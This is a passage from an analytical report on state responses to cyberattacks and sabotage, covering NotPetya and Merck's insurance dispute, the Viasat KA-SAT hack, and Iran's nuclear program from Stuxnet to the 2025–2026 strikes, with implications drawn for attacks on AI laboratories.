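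Ukraine's security services blamed Russia for NotPetya about half a year before any Western government did, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Britain and then the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on February 15, 2018, 233 days after the attack. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences", but did not call it an armed attack or a use of force. Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reports that an official, asked what the consequences would be, replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves."

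Four weeks later, the U.S. Treasury Department announced the sanctions in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. It named 24 people and organizations and cited election interference and intrusions into the energy sector as well as NotPetya. Nine of the 24 were already on the department's main sanctions list, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Those nine included the GRU, the military intelligence agency that the department held responsible for NotPetya.

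A grand jury indicted six GRU officers in October 2020, more than three years after the NotPetya attack. The U.S. Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists charges for ordinary crimes such as computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft. All six lived in Russia, so a trial was unlikely.

### Merck's dispute with its insurers

NotPetya also led to a lawsuit over whether the attack was "warlike". Merck had "all risks" property insurance, which covers any loss the policy does not specifically exclude. The policies covered corrupted data and software but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that Russia was very likely behind the malware. Most of the insurers refused to pay in August 2018, the month Merck sued them. About $700 million was still in dispute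 when the case reached an appeals court.

The insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike" but argued that it was "hostile", which they took to mean any government action that showed ill will. A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021. He reasoned that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept the old wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

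The appeals court agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023). It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a "non-military company" that sold accounting software to non-military customers, even if a government was behind the attack. That company was the Ukrainian software maker whose product carried the malware to Merck.

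In two earlier cases the judges discussed, however, the outcome depended on how closely the loss was connected to military action, so commercial ownership did not decide the matter by itself. In one, a milk-processing plant near Saigon burned down during the Vietnam War after an aircraft dropped a flare. The plant was as civilian as Merck, but the court applied a similar exclusion because the flare was part of a military operation. In the other, two merchant ships collided in a wartime convoy. The court blamed that loss on faulty navigation, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war.

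The ruling therefore has little bearing on war between states. The judges were interpreting a private contract and resolved any doubt against the insurer. They did not decide whether Russia was responsible, and they refused to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. They placed NotPetya "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", whereas the White House had cited it as evidence of Russia's involvement in the conflict in Ukraine. Neither description settles whether a state could have used force in self-defense.

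American courts have disagreed about whether the Korean War was a war. A Pennsylvania court decided that it was not, in the constitutional sense, and let a dead soldier's beneficiary collect a payment that his life insurance policy excluded in wartime. A New Jersey judge called that view absurd. Neither court was ruling on what governments could do in Korea.

New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before the argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). An AI laboratory with a defense contract could face a harder case than Merck did. If a rival state sabotaged software that the laboratory supplied to an army, the laboratory's insurers could argue that neither the laboratory nor its customer was "non-military" and that the attack had a military objective.

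### The four questions

| Question | Sony Pictures | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| What did the target do for the armed forces, and who knew? | Nothing known | Nothing that American officials mentioned |
| What did the United States call the attack? | "Cyber vandalism", then part of a threat to national security | "Reckless and indiscriminate", and part of Russia's campaign against Ukraine |
| What did it do in return? | Sanctions two weeks after blaming North Korea; possibly something covert | Sanctions four weeks after blaming Russia; indictments in 2020 |
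| Did the exchange climb or stop? | No visible escalation | No visible escalation, but the hacking continued |

Whether the victims did military work is less clear for NotPetya than for Sony, because large carriers such as Maersk and FedEx probably move some military cargo. But American officials spoke of lost money, delayed shipping and disrupted hospitals, so any military work had no visible effect on how they presented the attack.

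The table covers only the American response. Ukraine was the main target, but it was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, so any response to NotPetya is hard to separate from the rest of the war.

American officials' restraint may have prevented a larger conflict, but it did not end Russia's hacking. According to the 2020 indictment, the same GRU unit disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and was still attacking organizations in Georgia in 2019, well after the sanctions.

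### Possible reasons for the restraint

Doubt about who was responsible is a weak explanation for the limited US response. Even after publicly naming the attacker in both cases and saying it was confident, the United States chose sanctions. Uncertainty may still have affected the timing. By the time the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, Merck and Maersk had had almost eight months to recover, and no emergency remained that might have pushed leaders to act quickly.

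Accidental spillover can't explain the response to the Sony attack either, because the attackers chose the studio, but it could explain part of the response to NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* identified Ukrainian finance, energy and government as the primary targets and blamed the wider damage on the malware's "indiscriminate design". Russia cited the infected Russian computers when it denied responsibility, according to Fortune (2018). Those infections are poor evidence of innocence, but they suggest that the attackers had lost control of the malware. Still, the attackers must have known that foreign companies used the Ukrainian software, so at least some of the spillover was foreseeable.

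The attack on Sony was deliberate but damaged one company, while NotPetya cost more than $10 billion but was apparently not aimed at the American companies it hit. Neither case shows how the United States would respond if a state deliberately did billions of dollars of damage to an American company. Sabotage of a leading AI laboratory could easily be both deliberate and that expensive.

The remaining explanations are that the victims were commercial, that the attackers used software, and that nobody is known to have died. All three were true of both attacks, so comparing Sony with NotPetya cannot show which mattered. The 2022 cyberattack on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's military used, is more useful for judging whether commercial status mattered because its target was linked to a military. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of using software by describing the same damage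 from different weapons.

The cases offer some evidence that deaths would have changed how the attacks were treated. SecurityWeek reported that the White House described the Sony attack as a national security matter after the hackers invoked the September 11 attacks in their threats. NotPetya also came close to causing physical harm. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computer systems it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery. The appeals court found no evidence that the malware had injured or killed anyone, but this was partly luck. A death in one of those hospitals would have made it much harder to treat NotPetya as a financial crime, even though the malware and the attackers' intentions would have been the same.

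Two mild responses are a very small sample. If the chance of a forceful response to such an attack were 30 percent, two mild responses would still happen about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The Sony and NotPetya cases are good evidence that a costly cyberattack on a company doesn't usually lead to force, but they can't rule out that it sometimes would.

The attackers' identity may have mattered as much as the victims'. North Korea and Russia both had nuclear weapons, so an American president had reason to avoid force whatever the target. Domestic politics may also have delayed the response to NotPetya, since Axios described the Trump White House as reluctant to criticize Russia under any circumstances. A president would have the same nuclear reason to avoid force after a Chinese attack on an American laboratory, whether or not the laboratory had a military contract.

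## The 2022 attack on Viasat, a commercial network used by Ukraine's military

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia launched a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. The attack cut off tens of thousands of users, including Ukrainian military units. The United States eventually blamed Russia but did not treat it as an attack on itself.

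### The network and the damage

Viasat bought the KA-SAT business in April 2021 and left a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat to run the ground equipment. The service was mainly civilian, and independent distributors sold it mostly to households. But government contracts reviewed by Reuters showed that it also connected Ukrainian military and police units, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

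The attackers disabled modems but did not attack the satellite. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company stabilized the network within days, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

Viasat also said that the government customers it managed directly did not lose service. Ukrainian units may therefore have bought service through distributors, as households did. If so, Viasat may not have known which modems belonged to soldiers, even though the Ukrainian military's use of the network was public knowledge.

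The best-known civilian damage was in Germany, where operators lost their remote connection to thousands of wind turbines. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment* cites press reports that up to 5,800 turbines were affected. The turbines kept generating electricity but were less convenient to monitor and maintain.

### How much Ukraine's forces lost

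Accounts of the military damage differ. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Reporters assumed he meant military communications. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter, in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the satellite link was only a backup and that the army relied mainly on land lines, which kept working.

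Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, where a satellite backup would matter most if Russia jammed the radios. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told her it had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to have a huge effect.

Jon Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, considers it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Viasat hack worsened the Ukrainian military's communication problems during the defense of Kyiv. Commanders who fought there recalled that Russian jamming left officers with no link to front-line troops. They did not mention Viasat, but Bateman notes that soldiers in battle may not have been able to tell jamming from hacking. He also warns that Ukraine's government had reason to present an optimistic picture of the war.

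The evidence best supports a modest effect around Kyiv during the first days. Ukraine also quickly found a substitute in Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose terminals began to arrive four days after the attack.

### Attribution and response

Ukrainian officials blamed Russia within weeks, but the United States took longer. The White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger stopped short of naming Russia at a press conference in March, according to Nextgov's *US and Allies Attribute Attack on U.S. Satellite Provider in Ukraine* (2022). The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all blamed Russia on May 10, 75 days after the attack. By then Viasat had long since stabilized its network, and Russian troops had retreated from Kyiv.

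In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022), Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Russia had attacked commercial satellite networks "to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion" and described the effects elsewhere in Europe as "spillover". He presented the attack as one of Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine, and did not name Viasat or mention that it was an American company.

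In a declaration reproduced in full in the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), the EU called the attack "unacceptable" and said it had facilitated the invasion and caused "indiscriminate communication outages". Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022) reported that the EU had never before attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state. In the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, British officials judged it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible and believed the Ukrainian military was the primary target.

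The EU, Britain and the United States announced no new punishment for the attack that day. The EU said it was considering further steps, which would have required its members' unanimous agreement. Britain promised "severe consequences" but cited sanctions it had already imposed. The American cybersecurity agency CISA updated its security advice for satellite operators. The State Department's *U.S. Support for Connectivity and Cybersecurity in Ukraine* (2022) lists American help for Ukraine, including more than 6,750 satellite phones and other emergency communications devices. Some of that help began before the attack, so the help was only partly a response to it.

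All three were also punishing Russia heavily for the invasion. They may have seen little point in adding a separate penalty for the attack on the modems, so the lack of one does not prove they considered it minor.

The four questions have different answers for Ukraine, whose forces lost a service, and for the United States, whose company provided it.

| Question | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|
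| What did the target do for the armed forces, and who knew? | It connected some military units, probably as a backup, and this was public knowledge | Nothing known on the part of the network that failed |
| What did the victim call the attack? | Part of Russia's aggression, on land and in cyberspace | One of Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine |
| What did it do in return? | It was already fighting a full-scale war | It blamed Russia, issued security advice and helped Ukraine |
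| Did the exchange climb or stop? | The war went on regardless | No visible escalation |

### If the company had served American forces

American officials classified the attack by which army it was meant to hurt. Viasat's American nationality seems to have mattered little, which is consistent with the International Court of Justice's reasoning about the Texaco Caribbean, an American-owned tanker that did not fly the American flag. The damaged modems were in Ukraine and other European countries, and the attack is not known to have caused any deaths.

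The response might have been quite different if the modems had belonged to American troops in Germany. Those troops would have lost communications an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, and their commanders would have had to consider whether Russia was about to attack them too. American officials could not have called the damage spillover from a war between other countries. The public would also have had much stronger expectations of a response, because the US government has promised to defend its own forces and had made no such promise to Ukraine.

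The United States would still have had good reasons for restraint. Russia had nuclear weapons, and American forces probably had other ways to communicate. Sanctions and a covert response therefore seem more likely than an air strike, at least if nobody died. But the danger would have been greatest on the first night, when the United States might have put its forces on alert before anyone knew how far the attack extended.

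The Viasat case is therefore of little use for predicting how a state would respond to an attack on a company that supplies its own armed forces, and is more relevant to companies that supply a foreign army. If an American AI laboratory's models helped an ally fight a war, the laboratory could be attacked for that work without the US government treating the attack as a reason to use force.

### Russia's threats against commercial satellites

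Russia later openly claimed a right to attack such companies. On October 26, 2022, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could be a legitimate target for retaliation. He was complaining about Western use of civilian and commercial satellites to help Ukraine, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022). He had given a similar warning in September.

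The claim has some legal basis, because a satellite that carries an army's messages could qualify as a military objective. But Vorontsov spoke of retaliation and accused the United States and its allies of "indirect participation in military conflicts", according to the text quoted by EarthSky. He was therefore threatening the governments behind the companies as well as a useful target in Ukraine.

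White House spokesman John Kirby answered the next day with a promise that "any attack on US infrastructure" would meet an appropriate response, according to AFP's *US to 'hold Russia accountable' if satellites attacked* (2022). He did not limit the promise to satellites that served American forces.

If Kirby meant those words literally, the United States had already tolerated such attacks. Russia had disabled the Viasat modems eight months earlier. The Baker Institute's *Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, written seven months into the war, reports that Russia had also attacked Starlink without success. Kirby more likely meant the physical destruction of a satellite. That would give the United States a threshold between cyberattacks on a commercial network, which it had tolerated, and missile strikes on satellites, which it warned against. No official stated that threshold, so Russia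 had to infer it.

Russia could have carried out its threat, since it had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021. But nobody reported a Russian missile strike on a Western commercial satellite in the two years after the warning. Kirby's reply may have helped deter Russia, but Russia had other reasons to hold back. Destroying a few satellites would barely affect a network of thousands. Hunder (2025) also reported in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russian troops use Starlink widely too.

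By July 2025, Ukraine depended on Starlink far more than it had ever depended on Viasat. During the global Starlink outage that month, Hunder reported, Ukrainian crews flew combat missions without a video feed. A cyberattack that caused such an outage would test whether the United States would respond mildly to serious military harm if a foreign army suffered it.

### Lonergan's case that cyberattacks rarely escalate

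The political scientist Erica Lonergan and her co-authors have a more general explanation for mild responses to cyberattacks. They argue that cyber operations are weak tools of escalation because they take a long time to prepare and their effects are uncertain and often reversible. A leader who wants to hurt a rival at a particular moment may not have access to the right network, and can't be sure the attack will work. A victim that wants to retaliate in kind has the same problem, which gives both sides time to calm down. If the victim can repair the damage, it also has less reason to respond with missiles.

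Even people who studied the Viasat attack closely disagree about whether it helped Russia, and the attackers disabled more modems outside Ukraine than inside it. Such uncertain effects make this kind of attack a poor tool for deliberate escalation, but they also make inadvertent escalation more likely. If the German turbines had stopped and caused a blackout, a NATO member would have lost power on the morning of the invasion, and its allies would have had to decide whether Russia had meant to attack them too.

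Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore the modems disabled in the attack, and the company replaced many of them, but some users remained offline for more than two weeks. Unlike a household, a military unit that lost contact during the defense of Kyiv could not wait for a new modem, so the fact that equipment can be repaired is only partly reassuring when an army needs it immediately.

The evidence on how much preparation the attack needed is mixed. Thomas Rid, who studies cyber conflict, thought it "required less preparation than assumed", according to CyberScoop. Bateman argues that Russia must still have planned carefully to time its cyberattacks to the invasion. Russia also struggled to sustain them. According to Microsoft figures Bateman cites, destructive cyberattacks hit 22 Ukrainian organizations in the first week of the war. The average fell to about three attacks a week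 over the next five weeks and then to one. This supports Lonergan's broader point, since a state that runs out of cyberattacks within weeks can't easily use them to keep raising the pressure.

### The limits of a wartime case

The hardest objection to answer is that an attack that opens an invasion cannot show how a government would interpret the same attack in peacetime. Russian tanks were already crossing Ukraine's border, so Ukraine could hardly escalate in response to the loss of modems. Its response would probably have been the same whether cyberattacks were weak or strong tools of escalation.

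The invasion also removed most of the doubt about what the attack meant. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an attack on a military-linked laboratory raised a government's estimate of the chance of war from 2 percent to about 17 percent. With the same illustrative figures, a government that already saw a 90 percent chance of war would move only to about 99 percent:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99

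The second government would probably already have its forces on alert before the attack. The first government, attacked in peacetime, might put its forces on alert in response, so that attack could do more to start a crisis even though the damage was the same.

Supporters of Lonergan's argument can reply that the properties she describes also hold in peacetime, when software is just as uncertain and modems are just as replaceable. The response to NotPetya was mild even though the damage was far greater. The American response to Viasat also gives them some support, since the United States was not itself at war. But neither case involved an attack on the armed forces of the country that had to respond. If a defense ministry fears an invasion, knowing that its modems can be repaired will not greatly reassure it.

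The Viasat attack may have made later sabotage of commercial networks more likely to escalate. Russia invaded Ukraine about an hour after the attack, so a defense ministry that loses a commercial network during a standoff may now see the loss as a sign of imminent invasion, even if the attacker only wants to disrupt a company.

### Lonergan on AI and deterrence

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) is cautious about extending these lessons to AI. She recommends building on research into cyber deterrence because the two technologies share features such as secrecy and both civilian and military uses. But she leaves the question of how AI might cause escalation to future research.

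She cites MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effect on strategic stability. Like MIRI, she doubts that a state could define and monitor a clear red line against superintelligence. Deterring a particular military use of AI seems more feasible to her. Governments have largely failed to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific situations.

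However, Lonergan also suggests that a state might influence a rival's AI development by credibly threatening its data centers, power supplies and access to chips. If she is right that cyberattacks are too unreliable to be a good tool of escalation, they are also a poor basis for such a threat, because the rival may expect them to fail or expect to repair the damage. A state that wanted a more credible threat might turn to missiles, and the evidence of restraint after cyberattacks would then be of little use.

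She adds that deterrence will depend on private companies, whose interests may differ from their governments'. Viasat's network and Starlink both became targets because Ukraine's forces used them. The United States then had to decide how far to defend companies whose commercial services another country was using in a war.

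## Iran's nuclear program, from Stuxnet to the air strikes of 2025

Iran's nuclear program gives some evidence of what an attacker does when its first attempt falls short. Sony, NotPetya and Viasat can't show this because each was a single attack. Between about 2008 and 2025, Iran's enemies attacked the program with software, then explosives, assassinations and bombs, which is close to the order of the escalation ladder in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* cites the first of these attacks, Stuxnet, as a precedent. The program belonged to the Iranian state, which regarded it as vital, so nobody could treat an attack on it as a crime against a company, but Iran still played down Stuxnet.

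### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Iran's main plant for enriching uranium is at Natanz. Thousands of centrifuges there spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet to damage those centrifuges, according to participants in the operation cited in The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012). The operation began under President George W. Bush, and President Obama accelerated it.

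The attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary failure. One of them said they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, and intercepted messages suggested that the first breakdowns, in 2008, mystified the plant's staff. As long as Iran didn't recognize the sabotage, it couldn't learn from it what its enemies would tolerate.

The best evidence of the damage comes from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who regularly counted the centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used those counts in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to infer that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 the plant had at its peak. Up to 10 percent could break in a normal year, but these seem to have failed within a few months.

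Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, partly because a motor speed written into the code matched the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges. But they could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was built to attack, and a batch of badly made centrifuges was another possible explanation. The New York Times reported a similar number but a later date, with the attackers disabling nearly 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges in the summer of 2010, soon after the software had escaped onto the internet and researchers had begun to study it. There may have been two waves of damage, or one of the dates may be wrong.

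### The dispute over the delay

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed the program range from several years to no time. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. David Sanger, who wrote the New York Times article, said in an interview published by GBH (2012) that the American government's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018) puts the delay at more than a year. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, published by the Belfer Center, puts it at less than three months.

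Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. The targeted plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. Afterwards, Iran guarded its facilities more carefully, while foreign governments relaxed because they believed the program had suffered a major setback.

Much of this disagreement is about what Iran would have achieved without Stuxnet. Barzashka conceded that output might have grown faster without it, and Albright and his colleagues noted that output rose but stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. The same inspection data therefore fit both "no setback" and "a costly delay". In a later assessment that Dawn quoted, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the buildup of low-enriched uranium. That stockpile grew from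 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

The evidence best fits a delay of some months in expanding the plant, with little or no loss of uranium. The longer official estimate came from the government that ran the operation and had reason to think it had worked. Slayton argues that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, mainly because they needed detailed intelligence about the plant.

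### Iran's reaction

In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency said his staff's vigilance had stopped Stuxnet from doing any harm. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought Stuxnet was grave enough to be an armed attack, but Iran did not claim a right of self-defense in response.

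Iran's leaders played down the damage, which let them avoid choosing between starting a war they would probably lose and publicly failing to respond. They could do this because the attack was secret and killed nobody. An attack on a program that a state considers vital need not create pressure to respond with force if the state can plausibly tell its public that little happened.

Iran did respond later, though the evidence on its motives is uneven. The better documented response was against American banks. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly banks, with so much traffic that customers could not reach their accounts. The Justice Department counted attacks on more than 176 days and put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. In 2016 it charged seven Iranians who had worked for companies sponsored by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch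 of Iran's armed forces. Iran's foreign ministry objected that Washington had provided no documentary evidence, according to USIP's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*.

The best evidence that these attacks were retaliation is a secret NSA memo from April 2013, *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, published by The Intercept (2015). It says intercepted communications indicated that the attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew of them. American officials wrote the memo for one another, so they had little reason to shape it for the public. But it summarizes the intelligence in one sentence, outsiders can't check that intelligence, and "Western activities" could include more than Stuxnet.

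Sanctions are a plausible second motive. The Cipher Brief points out that the United States imposed new ones on Iran's oil and financial sectors in November 2011. Banks are an obvious target for a government angry about financial sanctions. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Iran was retaliating for pressure on its nuclear program, but only moderate evidence that it was retaliating for Stuxnet in particular.

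The evidence that Iran was retaliating for Stuxnet is even weaker for the attack on Saudi Aramco, which destroyed data on tens of thousands of the oil company's computers in August 2012. The NSA blamed Iran but gave no motive. It noted only that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack that April and that Iran had learned from it. Anderson and Sadjadpour write that the April attack, reportedly Israeli, overwrote hard drives at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company. If the attack on Aramco was retaliation, it was more likely for the damage to Iran's oil industry than for the damage to its centrifuges.

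Anderson and Sadjadpour conclude that Iran kept its disruptive cyberattacks limited, responding in kind and staying in cyberspace. The Washington Institute also considers the attacks calibrated to do harm without escalating the conflict. Iran also responded to the sabotage of a strategic state facility by attacking commercial companies. A government whose military-linked AI laboratory was sabotaged might also attack companies such as banks, because they are easier to reach than a rival's laboratories.

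The exchange of attacks subsided after 2015, when Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Anderson and Sadjadpour link the drop in disruptive attacks to that deal. The episode is the best evidence in this history that settling the underlying dispute can do more to reduce attacks than careful targeting by either side.

### Sabotage and assassinations in 2020 and 2021

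The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where workers assembled centrifuges. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons work. In April 2021, another explosion cut the power to the underground plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the blackout, but Israel did not officially claim responsibility for either.

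Iran responded to these attacks by speeding up enrichment, and did not fire missiles at Israel over any of them. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent. Within a week of the blackout, Iran began enriching to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The sabotage slowed the plant but also gave Iran's leaders an occasion to make the program more threatening.

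Escalation ladders rank hostile acts, so they do not include faster enrichment. A government could react to sabotage of its AI laboratory by giving the laboratory more money, better guards and fewer outside inspections. The saboteur would then face a more dangerous project, even though it would see no retaliation.

### June 2025, day by day

The open war of 2025 lasted twelve days:

- **June 13.** Israel bombed Natanz and other sites, and killed senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israeli cities that night.
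- **June 14 to 20.** The exchange widened. Israel hit fuel depots and a gas field on the 14th and an unfinished reactor at Arak on the 19th, the day an Iranian missile struck a hospital in Beersheba.
- **June 21.** American bombers dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A submarine fired cruise missiles at nuclear facilities in Isfahan. It was already June 22 in Iran.
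- **June 22.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said publicly that the mission had not been about regime change. Iran and Israel kept attacking each other.
- **June 23.** Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that serves as the forward headquarters of US Central Command. Hours later, President Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.
- **June 24.** Israel and Iran accused each other of breaking the ceasefire in its first hours. Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and the ceasefire then held.

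Israel's opening attack killed much of Iran's military leadership, so it was not a limited signal. The American strikes were narrower. They hit three nuclear sites in one night, and officials said the strikes had no wider aim.

Officials disagreed about what the bombs had achieved. Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to the program at months, while a Pentagon spokesman said a week later that it was up to two years. That range is close to the one estimated for Stuxnet, even though the bombs did far more physical damage.

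### Al Udeid as a calibrated signal

Iran's missile strike on Al Udeid met all four requirements of a limited attack unusually well: the attacker was known, the limit was recognizable, both sides interpreted that limit the same way, and there was a point at which both could stop.

Iran immediately acknowledged its strike on Al Udeid. Its Supreme National Security Council said it had fired 14 missiles because the Americans had dropped 14 bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. The number served as what Schelling called a focal point, a limit both sides could recognize without negotiating. Both governments already knew how many bombs had been dropped, and Iran would have had to explain firing more missiles than that.

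Iran also gave advance notice. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that the warning reached Washington through Qatar, which closed its airspace before the attack. At a rally in July, Trump described more direct contact, saying the Iranians told him when they would fire and asked to "take 14 shots" (TRT World, 2025). Whichever account is right, the base had largely emptied by the time the missiles arrived. American and Qatari defenses intercepted almost all of them, and nobody was hurt.

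The Institute for the Study of War judged that Iran had designed the attack to restore deterrence while preventing further escalation. At the time, Rising, Gambrell and Lidman (2025) reported that Iran had indicated it was ready to step back. Trump interpreted the attack the same way. He thanked Iran for "early notice" and called the response "very weak", according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. The Revolutionary Guards called the attack "devastating and powerful".

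Those incompatible descriptions helped limit the escalation. Iran's leaders could tell their public that they had avenged the bombing, Trump could tell his that it had succeeded without American losses, and neither government insisted that the other accept its version.

Al Udeid is also the most clearly military target in the cases so far. Iran fired ballistic missiles at it, and one destroyed a dome that housed secure communications equipment, as the Pentagon acknowledged weeks later. The United States still did not fire back. The target's military role mattered less than the absence of casualties, the warning, and the fact that the United States had struck first and expected some reply.

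The strike on Al Udeid may get too much credit for the ceasefire, however. Trump probably wanted the war to end anyway, and Iran had strong reasons to stop because Israel had badly damaged its air defenses and missile forces. A clear signal made it easier for the two governments to stop because both wanted to, but it can't persuade an opponent that wants to keep fighting, as Operation Rolling Thunder showed.

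### The strike on Al Asad in 2020

Iran had tried something similar five years earlier. On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Five days later, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at Al Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops, and at a second base in Erbil. Iraq's prime minister said Iran had warned his government shortly beforehand. American commanders, who also had their own intelligence, moved many people away and sent others to shelters.

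The strike killed no one, but doctors eventually diagnosed traumatic brain injuries in more than 100 American service members. The blasts were powerful enough to injure people inside shelters. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later estimated that 100 to 150 Americans might have died if he had not ordered an evacuation. The strike stayed within its apparent limit partly because the Americans took precautions that Iran did not control.

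The timing of the diagnoses also helped. The morning after the attack, Trump announced that no Americans had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be standing down. Most of the injuries came to light over the following weeks, after the exchange had ended, and Trump dismissed the first cases as headaches. A dozen deaths reported on the first night would have been much harder to dismiss.

Sabotage of an AI model could also do harm that takes weeks to find. Slow discovery is usually dangerous, but at Al Asad it gave both sides time to calm down. A delay would probably help again only if the victim's leaders wanted to avoid a war and the discovery did not suggest that another attack was coming. Finding that a military model had been tampered with might well suggest one.

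Hours after Iran's missile strike, Iranian air defense crews on alert for an American response mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. No Americans were among the dead. If many had been, a strike intended to end the crisis could have accidentally led to a new one.

The four questions give these answers for the three attacks most relevant to AI:

| Question | Stuxnet, with Iran as victim | US strikes of June 2025, with Iran as victim | Al Udeid, with the United States as victim |
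|---|---|---|---|
| What did the target do for the armed forces, and who knew? | Possible weapons work in future, which rivals openly suspected | The same | It was a regional headquarters, as everyone knew |
| What did the victim call the attack? | A cyberattack that did little or no harm | A grave violation of the UN Charter | "Very weak" |
| What did it do in return? | Probably contributed to the attacks on American banks | Fired 14 missiles at an American base after a warning | Nothing by force |
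| Did the exchange climb or stop? | It subsided after the 2015 deal, and sabotage resumed by 2020 | It stopped for eight months | It stopped for eight months |

### The return to war in 2026

The United States and Israel resumed bombing Iran, on a very different scale, on February 28, 2026, during talks over the nuclear program, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026). They carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Iran responded the same day with missiles and air strikes on Israel and five Arab countries, and during the war it hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

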